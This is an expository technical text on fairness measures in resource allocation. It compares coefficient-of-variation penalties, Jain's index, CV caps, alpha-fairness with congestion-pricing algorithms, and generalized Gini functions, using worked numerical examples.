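$$n\sigma^2 \;\geq\; d^2 + \frac{d^2}{n-1} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,d^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad z_i \leq \sqrt{n-1}.$$

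The bound holds with equality when one person is above the mean and everyone else is tied below it. The penalty form is therefore monotone for all utility vectors exactly when

$$\lambda \leq \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

Suppose ten people each have a utility of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, so the score is 1.0. If one person's utility rises to 2, the mean rises to 1.1, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.3, so the score drops to 0.8 although nobody lost. At the limit for ten people, $\lambda = 1/3$, the score stays at 1.0, which satisfies monotonicity but not strong Pareto. Strong Pareto needs a $\lambda$ strictly below the limit.

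| Number of people | Largest safe $\lambda$ |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

With two people and $\lambda = 1$, the score is the mean minus half the gap between their utilities. This equals the lower utility, so the penalty form coincides with maximin. With 10,000 people, the largest safe $\lambda$ is so small that a CV of 1 lowers the score by only 1%.

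The limit covers the worst possible vector, which a particular problem may never come near. If the constraints guarantee that nobody ends up more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, $\lambda = 1/3$ is safe for any number of people. Without such a guarantee, we can multiply the largest $z_i$ in the solution by $\lambda$. If the result is above 1, taking utility from the best-off person and discarding it would raise the score.

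### Multiplying the mean by Jain's index

The product form avoids having to choose a weight:

$$W(u) = \bar u \, J(u) = \frac{\bar u}{1 + CV^2}.$$

It gives 3.81 for A, 4.87 for B and 3 for C. It has no parameter, but how inequality discounts the mean is still a choice, and a steep discount can break monotonicity.

Amiel and Cowell give an example with the Gini index $G$ in place of the CV. Three people have incomes of 3,500, 4,000 and 4,500, and the richest person's income then rises to 4,600. The score $\bar u(1-G)/(1+G)$, which other economists had proposed, falls from 3,579 to 3,572. The gentler discounts $\bar u(1-G)$ and $\bar u/(1+G)$ never fall when one person's income rises. Amiel and Cowell show that any score built from the mean and an inequality measure has this property if a small gain to any one person adds more through the mean than it subtracts through inequality.

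For the product with Jain's index, the condition works out neatly. A small gain to person $i$ lowers the score if

$$u_i > 1.5\,u_f,$$

where $u_f$ is the fair allocation mark. Jain's index alone falls as soon as $u_i$ exceeds $u_f$, so multiplying by the mean moves the danger point up by half. It remains to find how far above the mark anyone can be. The ratio $u_i/u_f$ is largest when all the others are equal. If they each have 1 and person $i$ has $t$, the ratio is

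$$\frac{t\,(t + n - 1)}{t^2 + n - 1},$$

which peaks at $t = 1 + \sqrt n$ with a value of $(1 + \sqrt n)/2$. This is at most 1.5 exactly when $n \leq 4$. The product form is therefore monotone for up to four people and not beyond.

With five people the failure is mild. The score falls from 1.08 at (1, 1, 1, 1, 2) to 1.00 at (1, 1, 1, 1, 6), the same as if all five had 1. With ten people, nine of them at 1, the score falls as the tenth rises from 1.65 to about 16. When the tenth has 10, the score is 0.63, compared with 1 when all ten have 1, so an optimizer choosing between the two would leave all ten at 1. Since most applications involve more than four people, the product form needs the same kind of check as the penalty form, which is to compare the highest utility in the solution with 1.5 times the fair allocation mark.

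### Capping the CV while maximizing the total

We can maximize the total while requiring the CV to stay below some limit $c$, instead of mixing inequality into the score. Bhadoriya, Deka and Sundar (2025) argue for this approach in *A Family of Convex Models to Achieve Fairness through Dispersion Control*. They say that optimizing a fairness index directly tends to give either a model that is hard to solve or a single fair solution that sacrifices too much efficiency.

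For nonnegative utilities, squaring and rearranging $CV \leq c$ gives

$$\sqrt{n \sum_i u_i^2} \;\leq\; \sqrt{1 + c^2}\,\sum_i u_i.$$

The left side is proportional to the length of the vector $u$ and the right side is linear in $u$. A constraint of this type is a *second-order cone* constraint, which standard software for convex problems handles well. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024), in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, use a version of it to decide which customers of a damaged power grid lose supply. They replace $c$ with a number $\varepsilon$ from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (everyone equal), and require

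$$J(u) \geq \frac{(1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon\sqrt n)^2}{n}.$$

Tightening the cap shrinks the set of allowed vectors, so the best attainable total cannot rise. A decision maker who wants to keep a given share of the uncapped maximum total, such as 90%, can find the tightest cap that allows it by bisection on $\varepsilon$.

The parameter $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret because the same value sets a looser cap for a larger group. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the CV can be as high as 1.14 for ten people and 1.66 for a thousand. It is clearer to state the cap as a CV or as a value of Jain's index and convert that to $\varepsilon$.

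Linear constraints can do a similar job. Bhadoriya and colleagues replace the sum of squares with higher powers, and in the limit their constraint says that no person's share of the total may exceed

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\varepsilon}.$$

With ten people and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, nobody may have more than 18% of the total. They prove that every vector that passes this test also satisfies the cone constraint with the same $\varepsilon$. Another option is to require the highest utility to be at most $K$ times the lowest. A theorem by Jain and colleagues then guarantees a Jain's index of at least $4K/(K+1)^2$, which is 0.75 for $K = 3$ and corresponds to a CV of at most 0.58.

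A cap on the CV can still cause leveling down. B has a CV of 0.16, so a cap of 0.1 leaves only C, which everyone likes less than B.

| Objective | A | B | C | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean minus $0.2\sigma$ | 5.09 | 4.84 | 3 | A |
| Mean minus $0.5\sigma$ | 3.73 | 4.59 | 3 | B |
| Mean times Jain's index | 3.81 | 4.87 | 3 | B |
| Mean, with CV at most 0.5 | excluded | 5 | 3 | B |
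| Mean, with CV at most 0.1 | excluded | excluded | 3 | C |

If people's utilities can be cut freely, the optimizer can meet the cap of 0.1 with a smaller loss of total utility by trimming B to about (4, 5, 5). This still takes a unit from person 3 without benefiting anyone. To check for this, we can solve the problem again without the cap, requiring that nobody gets less than in the capped solution. If the total rises, the cap is lowering somebody's utility without raising anyone else's, and whoever set it should decide whether they want that.

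We can also swap the roles and maximize Jain's index subject to a minimum total. Xie and Weber do this for users who share a radio channel and transmit at random, where a transmission fails if two users send at once. A single user can deliver one packet per time slot, but ten users with equal access deliver at most 0.39 in total. If the required total is 0.2, every equal split with a total between 0.2 and 0.39 has an index of 1, so the model also needs a rule that selects the one with the highest total.

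### Solving these models

Suppose the utilities can vary continuously and the constraints are linear. Minimizing the CV, with or without a floor on total utility, means minimizing a ratio. Chen and Hooker remove the ratio by writing $u = u'/t$ with an extra variable $t > 0$ and fixing the mean of $u'$ at 1. The CV of $u$ is then the standard deviation of $u'$, and a constraint $Au \leq b$ becomes $Au' \leq tb$, which is still linear. A floor $T$ on the total becomes $tT \leq n$. Minimizing the variance of $u'$ gives the same answer as minimizing its standard deviation, so the problem is a convex quadratic program, for which fast solvers exist.

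The penalty form is concave, and we can write it as a second-order cone program that maximizes $\bar u - \lambda s$ subject to $s \geq \sigma$, where $s$ is a new variable. A cap on the CV also gives a second-order cone program.

The product form is not concave, even with two people, so a solver that climbs from a starting point may stop at a solution that is not the best. A safer method fixes the total at some value $T$, minimizes the sum of squares, and records the score

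$$\frac{T^3}{n^2 \sum_i u_i^2}.$$

Repeating this over a grid of totals reduces a difficult problem to a series of easy ones.

Yes-or-no decisions, such as which patients to treat, make all of these models much harder to solve, because the solver has to search over combinations. Even continuous problems can be difficult if the feasible set is not convex. Bin Sediq (2013) studied how to get the highest total for each level of Jain's index in wireless networks, which in general requires solving nonconvex problems. The thesis gives conditions, which many radio scheduling problems meet, under which the problems become convex. It also shows that alpha-fairness always attains the best trade-off between the total and Jain's index for two users, but that with more users its total can fall arbitrarily far below the best total at the same index. This is a reason to use the cap if a regulator or contract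 specifies Jain's index. Otherwise it is a weak argument against alpha-fairness, which isn't designed to optimize that index.

### When to report the CV instead of optimizing it

The CV works as an objective when the total is fixed, or when an equal spread is the goal, as in balancing battery use across a fleet of vehicles. A cap on the CV suits a decision maker who has a definite limit on inequality and accepts the possible leveling down. In most other cases it is safer to optimize a monotone welfare function and compute the CV afterwards. The same caution applies to learning agents whose rewards use the CV.

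A reported CV should come with the mean and the lowest utility. Cutting person 3 in allocation A from 12 to 4.33 raises Jain's index from 0.64 to 0.80, and a reader who sees only the index would mistake that for an improvement. The number of people matters too, because the index cannot fall below $1/n$. A score of 0.5 is the worst possible result for two people, but for a hundred people it is the score when fifty of them share everything equally.

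## Alpha-fairness

Alpha-fairness cannot cause the leveling down that the coefficient of variation can, because its score rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses. It applies one concave function to every utility and adds up the results:

$$W_\alpha(u) = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \geq 0,\ \alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1(u) = \sum_i \log u_i.$$

The logarithm at $\alpha = 1$ continues the formula used for other values of $\alpha$. Subtracting the constant $1/(1-\alpha)$ from every term doesn't change how allocations are ranked, and $(u^{1-\alpha} - 1)/(1-\alpha)$ approaches $\log u$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

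### Marginal weights and special cases

A small gain to person $i$ raises the score by $u_i^{-\alpha}$ per unit. In allocation A, (1, 5, 12), a unit for person 1 counts $12^\alpha$ times as much as a unit for person 3, which is 12 times at $\alpha = 1$ and 144 times at $\alpha = 2$. Chen and Hooker interpret this as an exchange rate, where a unit for person $i$ offsets a loss of $(u_j/u_i)^\alpha$ units to a better-off person $j$. The rate is always at least 1, so the function satisfies the Pigou-Dalton condition.

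The rate holds only for small changes. At $\alpha = 1$, raising person 1 from 1 to 2 makes up for cutting person 3 from 12 to 6, since the product stays at 60. Person 3 loses 6 units, rather than the 12 that the rate would imply.

When $\alpha$ is above 1, each person's term in the sum is negative and approaches zero as their utility grows, which limits how much any gain can add. At $\alpha = 2$, raising one person's utility from 2 adds less than 0.5, however large the increase. If another person's utility drops from 1 to 2/3, the sum falls by 0.5, so no gain to the first person can make up for the loss.

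The table gives the equally distributed equivalent of A, B and C, which are (1, 5, 12), (4, 5, 6) and (3, 3, 3).

| $\alpha$ | Name | What it optimizes | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Utilitarian | Highest sum | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | | Highest sum of square roots | 4.99 | 4.97 | 3 |
| 1 | Proportional fairness | Highest product | 3.91 | 4.93 | 3 |
| 2 | Minimum potential delay | Lowest sum of reciprocals | 2.34 | 4.86 | 3 |
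| $\to \infty$ | Maximin | Highest minimum | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The ranking of A and B reverses at $\alpha \approx 0.51$. *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) explains that the name at $\alpha = 2$ comes from networks. Sending a file at rate $u$ takes time proportional to $1/u$, so minimizing the sum of reciprocals minimizes total transfer time.

The raw scores are hard to interpret. At $\alpha = 2$, A scores −1.28, and adding a third person with a utility of 4 to the vector (4, 4) lowers the score from −0.50 to −0.75. The equally distributed equivalent is better for comparing groups of different sizes, since it stays at 4 when the third person is added.

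### From income inequality to network traffic

Atkinson came to this function through incomes. If $\alpha$ stands for his inequality aversion parameter, the equally distributed equivalent is

$$u_e = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

or the geometric mean when $\alpha = 1$. For a fixed group, $u_e$ and $W_\alpha$ always rank vectors alike. When $\alpha$ is below 1, both rise with the sum of $u_i^{1-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is above 1, both fall as that sum rises, $W_\alpha$ because of the negative divisor and $u_e$ because of the negative exponent. Atkinson's inequality index ranks them differently because it leaves out the mean.

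Engineers reached the same function while studying how computers should share a network without central control. ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion* summarizes the 1998 paper by Frank Kelly, A. K. Maulloo and D. K. H. Tan. They showed that simple rules resembling TCP, the protocol that sets sending rates for much of the Internet, can reach a weighted form of proportional fairness. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, wanted a definition that covered both proportional fairness and maximin. They call a feasible vector $x^*$ fair if every other feasible vector $x$ satisfies

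$$\sum_i \frac{x_i - x_i^*}{(x_i^*)^\alpha} \leq 0.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the left side is the sum of everyone's percentage changes. For any $\alpha$, it is the first-order change in $W_\alpha$ when we move from $x^*$ to $x$. Since $W_\alpha$ is concave, $x^*$ passes this test exactly when it maximizes $W_\alpha$, provided the feasible set is convex, as it is when links have fixed capacities. Xie and Weber note that economists call nearly the same function isoelastic utility.

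The equivalence can fail when the decision maker must choose from a short list of options. If only A, B and C are feasible, B has the largest product. Moving from B to A changes the three utilities by −75%, 0% and +100%, which adds up to +25%, so B fails the test. A and C also fail. If the decision maker can mix the options, running A one-sixth of the time and B the rest gives average utilities of (3.5, 5, 7), which have a product of 122.5 and pass the test.

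### Five conditions that lead to the power family

Welfare economics has a standard reason for using the alpha-fairness function rather than another concave one, which is that only sums of powers or logarithms satisfy a set of five conditions. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), which applies welfare functions to automated decisions, sets out this argument.

| Condition | Requirement | What it excludes |
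| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetry | Swapping two people's utilities changes nothing | Extra weight for particular people |
| Continuity | Very small changes in utility do not overturn a strict ranking | Leximin |
| Monotonicity | The score rises if someone gains and nobody loses | Maximin, the coefficient of variation, Jain's index |
| Separability | People whom the choice leaves unaffected have no influence on it | Generalized Gini with unequal weights, mean minus $\lambda\sigma$ |
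| Common unit | Multiplying all utilities by one positive number keeps the ranking | The sum of $-e^{-u_i}$ |

With three or more people, the first four conditions imply that the score is equivalent to a sum $\sum_i \phi(u_i)$ for a single increasing function $\phi$. The last condition determines $\phi$. Rescaling by $b$ preserves every ranking only if $\phi(bu)$ equals $\phi(u)$ times a constant plus another constant, where both constants may depend on $b$. Then $\phi'(bu)/\phi'(u)$ depends only on $b$, so $\phi'(u)$ is proportional to $u^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$, and integrating gives the power family.

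Without the last condition, the ranking can depend on the unit in which utility is measured. For example, the sum of $-e^{-u_i}$ ranks (2, 3) above (1, 5). In a unit ten times as large, the same utilities become (0.2, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.5), and the ranking reverses.

The five conditions also allow negative values of $\alpha$, such as $\alpha = -1$, which gives the sum of squares. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) adds the Pigou-Dalton condition, which rules them out. Further conditions on scale give $u_e$ instead of $W_\alpha$.

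Separability is the condition most open to dispute. Suppose persons 1 and 2 can have utilities (1, 15) or (5, 8), and person 3's utility is the same either way. A generalized Gini function with weights 3, 2 and 1 prefers (1, 15) by 53 to 51 if person 3 has 20. If person 3 has 1, it prefers (5, 8) by 21 to 20. Under alpha-fairness, person 3's term cancels out, so the ranking doesn't depend on person 3's utility. This is convenient because a hospital can compare two treatment plans without knowing how well everybody else in the country is doing.

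Alpha-fairness is separable, so a person's loss counts the same whatever happens to others. Wei (2025), in *Measure of Morality*, compares (10, 10, 10, 1) with (10, 1, 1, 1). The second vector is further from equality, but Wei finds something especially bad in the first, where one person bears all of the disadvantage while the others live well. A separable function can't represent this, because it counts each fall from 10 to 1 as the same loss of welfare. Measured from (10, 10, 10, 10), the second vector therefore loses exactly three times as much as the first.

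With only two people, separability follows from monotonicity. *From Fairness to Efficiency in Repeated Bilateral Trade* (2026), which scores the gains of a buyer and a seller, therefore directly assumes that the score is a kind of average of the two gains, taken on some common value scale. Together with the common unit, this assumption again leads to the power family.

### Separating fairness from the total

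Inequality measures can disagree wildly about magnitude. Lan, in *Fairness*, an encyclopedia article, compares (1, 2, 3) with (1, 10, 100). Dividing the lowest allocation by the highest gives 0.33 and 0.01, which makes (1, 2, 3) about 33 times as fair. Jain's index gives 0.86 and 0.41, which makes it about twice as fair. Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010), in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, tried to bring such measures under one set of axioms and to connect them with alpha-fairness. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (2022) restates their five axioms:

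- Continuity: the measure has no jumps.
- Homogeneity: multiplying everyone's allocation by the same number changes nothing.
- Saturation: when everyone has the same amount, adding one more user changes the value by a proportion that vanishes as the group grows. This is a technical condition.
- Partition: we can split the users into two groups and compute the fairness of the whole as the fairness between the groups' totals, times a generalized average of the fairness within each group.
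- Monotonicity: for two users, fairness falls as the gap between them widens.

The partition axiom leaves open which kind of average to use. Choosing a power function with exponent $\beta$, and weights that depend on the groups' totals, gives

$$f_\beta(u) = \operatorname{sgn}(1-\beta)\left[\sum_i s_i^{1-\beta}\right]^{1/\beta}, \qquad s_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

For $\beta$ below 1, $f_\beta$ is an effective number of users. It equals $k$ when $k$ users share everything equally and the rest get nothing. At $\beta = -1$ it is $n$ times Jain's index, and as $\beta$ approaches 0 it becomes the exponential of the entropy of the shares. For $\beta$ above 1, $f_\beta$ is negative and its best value is $-n$.

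| Allocation | Total | $\beta = -1$ (Jain) | $\beta \to 0$ (entropy) | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 18 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 2.49 | −4.81 |
| B | 15 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.98 | −3.04 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The partition rule at $\beta = -1$ can be applied to A with persons 1 and 2 in one group and person 3 in the other. The groups' totals, 6 and 12, amount to 1.80 effective users. The first group has 1.38 effective users within it and the second has 1, which average to 1.06 under the rule's weights. The rule multiplies the two results, which gives $1.80 \times 1.06 = 1.91$ for A.

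The five axioms produce the family only after someone picks the power function and the weights. *Multi-Resource Allocation* (Joe-Wong, Sen and colleagues, 2012) describes a four-axiom version in which the only possible family is this one, extended by a power of the total. Chen and Hooker object, more basically, that it is unclear how to judge whether the partition axiom suits a given application. An engineer who has to justify an objective to users will probably find the exchange rate easier to defend than the axioms.

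What the theory does offer is a way to take alpha-fairness apart. Write $T$ for the total. For $\alpha > 0$ other than 1,

$$W_\alpha(u) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\; T^{1-\alpha}\; |f_\alpha(u)|^{\alpha}.$$

Maximizing this is the same as maximizing

$$\log T + \lambda\, g_\alpha(u), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{|1-\alpha|},$$

where $g_\alpha$ is $\log f_\alpha$ for $\alpha < 1$ and $-\log |f_\alpha|$ for $\alpha > 1$. The term $g_\alpha$ depends only on shares, so it doesn't change when everyone's utility doubles. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the weight $\lambda$ is 1, and the score amounts to the total times the effective number of users. This is 44.9 for A, 44.7 for B and 27 for C, which explains why A and B are almost tied in the earlier table.

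Lan and colleagues proved that this $\lambda$ is the largest weight on fairness that still respects Pareto improvements. The reason is visible in the slope of the score when person $i$ gains. With $\kappa = \lambda |1-\alpha|/\alpha$, the slope is

$$\frac{1-\kappa}{T} + \kappa\,\frac{u_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j u_j^{1-\alpha}}.$$

Alpha-fairness has $\kappa = 1$, so the first term vanishes and the slope is always positive. A larger $\lambda$ makes the first term negative, and for a person who is far enough ahead, the second term is too small to offset it.

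The range of this result matters:

- For $\alpha > 1$ the limit is exact for any group of two or more.
- For $0 < \alpha < 1$ it is exact only if the rule has to work for groups of every size. With two people and $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight could rise from 1 to 5.8 before a gain lowered the score.
- At $\alpha = 1$ the split breaks down. $f_1$ is $n$ for every positive vector and $\lambda$ is infinite, so proportional fairness appears only as a limit.
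- For $\beta < 0$, where Jain's index is, no positive weight is safe for groups of every size. The mean times $J^\lambda$ is monotone only if $\lambda \leq 1/(\sqrt n - 1)$, which is 1 for four people and 0.11 for a hundred.

The last case explains the problem with multiplying the mean by Jain's index, which comes from a part of the family that no alpha-fair objective uses.

### Is a larger α fairer?

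The weight $\lambda$ can't be the reason people often call a larger $\alpha$ fairer. It rises from 0 at $\alpha = 0$ to infinity as $\alpha$ approaches 1, then falls to 2 at $\alpha = 2$ and approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows further. The measure $g_\alpha$ that it multiplies also changes with $\alpha$. Lan remarks that the extremes are intuitive but that it is unclear what it would mean for $\alpha = 3$ to be fairer than $\alpha = 2$.

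The statement has a precise meaning if we compare two small changes. One moves everybody 1% of the way toward the mean, which keeps the total fixed. The other gives everybody the same small amount. For allocation A, the move toward the mean is worth as much as giving everyone 0.037 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.048 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.050 at $\alpha = 3$. In general it is worth 1% of

$$\bar u - \frac{\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha}}{\sum_i u_i^{-\alpha}}.$$

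The fraction is an average of the utilities with weights $u_i^{-\alpha}$. As $\alpha$ grows, these weights shift toward the people with the lowest utilities, so the average falls and the value of equalizing rises. A larger $\alpha$ is fairer in this sense for every unequal vector, although going from 2 to 3 makes little difference for A. A similar result holds for large changes. If alpha-fairness ranks an equal split above some unequal vector, it still does at any higher $\alpha$, because $u_e$ falls as $\alpha$ rises.

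The chosen allocation does not necessarily get steadily better for the worst-off person as α increases. Suppose the options are P = (2, 2, 20) and Q = (1.8, 8, 8).

| $\alpha$ | Choice | Lowest utility | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | P | 2 | 24 |
| 1 | Q | 1.8 | 17.8 |
| 8 | P | 2 | 24 |

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 can lower the lowest utility, and raising it from 1 to 8 can raise the total. Engineers long assumed that a larger $\alpha$ could not raise the total, because every published example showed a conflict between fairness and throughput. In *Counter-intuitive throughput behaviors in networks under end-to-end control*, Tang, Wang and Low (2006) found a network in which a larger $\alpha$ increases total throughput, so that maximin carries more traffic than proportional fairness. The total can't rise from its value at $\alpha = 0$, which is the maximum by definition. They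 also found that adding capacity can reduce the total. Joe-Wong and colleagues proved a related result for datacenters that share several resources. So an operator who wants to know how a higher $\alpha$ affects the total has to solve the problem at several values of $\alpha$.

### Computing the optimum from prices

For $\alpha > 0$ and a convex feasible set, exactly one vector maximizes $W_\alpha$, and a general-purpose convex solver will find it. The network engineers' method avoids a central solver by putting a price on each scarce resource.

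Take a datacenter from Joe-Wong and colleagues, with 4 CPUs and 6 gigabytes of memory. Each of user 1's jobs needs 3 CPUs and 2 gigabytes, and each of user 2's jobs needs 1 CPU and 2 gigabytes. Let a user's utility be the number of jobs they can run, counting fractions. If a CPU has price $p$ and a gigabyte has price $m$, one more job costs user 1 $q_1 = 3p + 2m$ and user 2 $q_2 = p + 2m$. Each user takes on jobs until the marginal weight equals the cost:

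$$u_i^{-\alpha} = q_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u_i = q_i^{-1/\alpha}.$$

The prices then adjust. If demand for a resource exceeds its capacity, its price rises, and if some capacity is idle, the price falls, though never below zero. For a resource $l$ and a small step size $\gamma$,

$$p_l \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; p_l + \gamma\,(\text{demand}_l - \text{capacity}_l)\bigr).$$

At $\alpha = 1$, with free memory and a CPU price of 1, the users want to run 0.33 jobs and 1 job, which would use only 2 of the 4 CPUs. At a price of 0.25, they want 8 CPUs. At 0.5, they run 0.67 and 2 jobs, which use exactly 4 CPUs. These jobs need 5.3 gigabytes, so memory is not scarce and its price stays at zero. Every resource with a positive price is fully used, and each user's marginal weight equals their cost. For a concave objective, these conditions are enough to prove that the allocation is optimal.

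| $\alpha$ | User 1's jobs | User 2's jobs | Total | CPU price | Memory price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.46 | 2.31 | 0.47 | 0 |

In a network, the resources are links, and a connection's total price is the sum of the link prices along its route. Each link needs to measure only its own load, and each sender needs to know only the total price on its route. Kelly's group described two kinds of algorithm that work this way. According to *Fairness and stability of end to end congestion control*, in *primal* algorithms senders average out noisy signals from the network, while in *dual* algorithms links do the averaging and send back more explicit prices. Both settle at a proportionally fair allocation.

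Mo and Walrand's method uses no explicit signals. A sender can measure how long its packets wait in queues. The number of its packets waiting equals its rate times that delay, so if the sender keeps this number constant, its rate is inversely proportional to the delay. This is the price rule at $\alpha = 1$, with delay as the price.

*Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem* (2018) multiplies person $i$'s term by a weight $w_i$ to account for connections of unequal importance, which changes the rule to $u_i = (w_i/q_i)^{1/\alpha}$. *Network iso-elasticity and weighted α-fairness* (2012) describes standard TCP as the case $\alpha = 2$ with $w_i = 1/T_i^2$, where $T_i$ is the round-trip time of a packet and its acknowledgment. The rate is then $1/(T_i\sqrt{q_i})$, so at the same price, a connection with twice the round-trip time gets half the rate. Mo and Walrand cite this penalty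 as a reason to call TCP unfair.

The price rule is fragile when $\alpha$ is small. A 1% rise in price lowers demand by about $1/\alpha$ percent, which is 10% at $\alpha = 0.1$, so prices must change in very small steps to avoid overshooting. At $\alpha = 0$ the rule is undefined. It can also fail for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit a patient, because there may be no prices at which demand matches capacity.

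### Zero and negative utilities

When $\alpha \geq 1$, a single utility of zero makes the score minus infinity. *From Fairness to Efficiency in Repeated Bilateral Trade* treats this as a possible axiom, under which a split that gives one side everything must count as having no fairness, so $\alpha$ must be at least 1. When $\alpha < 1$, a large enough gain to others makes up for a zero. For example, at $\alpha = 0.5$, (0, 16) scores the same as (4, 4).

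The axiom causes trouble when zeros are unavoidable. If one patient out of a thousand can't benefit from any available treatment, every plan ties at minus infinity. A common fix is to add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every utility, but the ranking can depend heavily on its size. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the adjusted products for (0, 9, 9) and (1, 2, 2) are 0.8 and 4.1, so (1, 2, 2) ranks higher. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they are 8.3 and 4.9, so (0, 9, 9) ranks higher. A cleaner approach is to first maximize the number of people with positive utility, then the product of their utilities.

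When utilities are negative, the alpha-fairness formula can return a meaningless number. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) restricts this family to nonnegative entries for that reason. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the square root of a negative number isn't real, so the program at least fails visibly. At $\alpha = 2$, each term is $-1/u$, which is −0.2 for a utility of 5 and +1 for a utility of −1, so maximizing the sum favors the loss over the gain. At $\alpha = 3$, utilities of 2 and −2 score the same. Adding a constant to make all utilities positive avoids these errors, but it can change which option wins, as any shift of the zero point can.

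Harms such as error rates are positive, so the formula can be computed on them, but minimizing it favors unequal distributions. For example, the sum of square roots is 0.63 for error rates of (0, 0.4) and 0.89 for (0.2, 0.2), so minimizing it selects the uneven split. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* shows that moving harm away from the people who bear the most requires a power above 1. The sum of squares is 0.16 for the uneven split and 0.08 for the even split, so minimizing it selects the even one.

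## The generalized Gini function

Alpha-fairness weights people by how much they have, which is why zeros and negative utilities cause it trouble. The generalized Gini function (GGF) weights them by their place in the ranking from worst-off to best-off:

$$W(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, u_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 \geq w_2 \geq \dots \geq w_n \geq 0,$$

where $u_{(1)}$ is the lowest utility and $u_{(n)}$ the highest. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no ranking, so we can let them add up to 1. A group in which everyone has $c$ then scores $c$, which means the score is its own equally distributed equivalent.

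Utilities can be negative, so the formula can also be applied to harms. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, error rates of (0, 0.4) score −0.3 and error rates of (0.2, 0.2) score −0.2, so the even split scores higher. In *Multi-objective Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2017) do the equivalent for the cells of a battery by putting the largest weight on the cell that degrades most and minimizing the weighted sum.

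Operations researchers know the formula as an *ordered weighted average*, a class of functions that Ronald Yager introduced in 1988. The class also includes functions whose weights rise from the lowest utility to the highest, such as one that puts all the weight on the highest. The GGF is an ordered weighted average whose weights never rise in that order.

### The mean times one minus the Gini index

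The best-known GGF is Sen's welfare measure, $\bar u(1 - G)$, where $G$ is the Gini index. *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient* (2025) traces the use of $G$ in a welfare function to Sen's writings from 1973 onward.

To find its weights, add up the gaps between all pairs of people. The person at rank $k$ is above $k-1$ people and below $n-k$, so $u_{(k)}$ enters the sum with a coefficient of $(k-1) - (n-k) = 2k - n - 1$. Dividing the sum by $n^2 \bar u$ gives $G$, and therefore

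$$\bar u\,(1 - G) = \sum_k \left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{2k-n-1}{n^2}\right) u_{(k)} = \sum_k \frac{2(n-k)+1}{n^2}\, u_{(k)}.$$

For three people the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. We can check them on (0, 1, 1). The mean is 2/3 and the gaps between pairs add up to 2, so $G = 2/(9 \cdot 2/3) = 1/3$ and the measure is $2/3 \cdot (1 - 1/3) = 4/9$. The weighted sum is $0 + 3/9 + 1/9$, which is also 4/9.

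Published weights are worth checking this way. *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) uses weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 for the Gini index of three people. Its formula leaves out a constant $1/n$ and gives an index of 0 for (0, 1, 1). The error is harmless in the paper's application, where items in a recommender system share a fixed total of exposure, because adding a constant to every weight then shifts all scores equally. When the total can vary, these weights can give a different ranking from the correct ones, which are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 rank (3, 5, 10) above (4, 5, 6), by 29 to 28, but weights of 5, 3 and 1 rank it below, by 40 to 41.

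Sen's measure respects Pareto improvements for any number of people, because even the smallest weight, $1/n^2$, is positive. The mean minus $\lambda$ standard deviations does so only if $\lambda$ shrinks as the group grows. The difference lies in how much one person can add to the penalty. Any GGF is the mean minus the penalty

$$\sum_k \left(\frac{1}{n} - w_k\right) u_{(k)},$$

a split that *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* makes for costs. A gain of one unit raises the mean by $1/n$ and the penalty by at most $1/n$, so the score cannot fall.

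Giving a unit to the best-off person in a large group raises both the average and inequality, and the two effects nearly cancel. Among 10,000 people, a unit for the best-off person counts 1/19,999 as much as a unit for the worst-off. The weights fall in equal steps, so the person in the middle counts about half as much as the worst-off.

### From the sum to the minimum with one parameter

*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes Sen's measure as the expected value of the lower of two incomes drawn at random. For the incomes (0, 1, 1), the lower of two draws is 1 only if both are 1, which happens with probability $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$. Otherwise it is 0, so the measure is 4/9.

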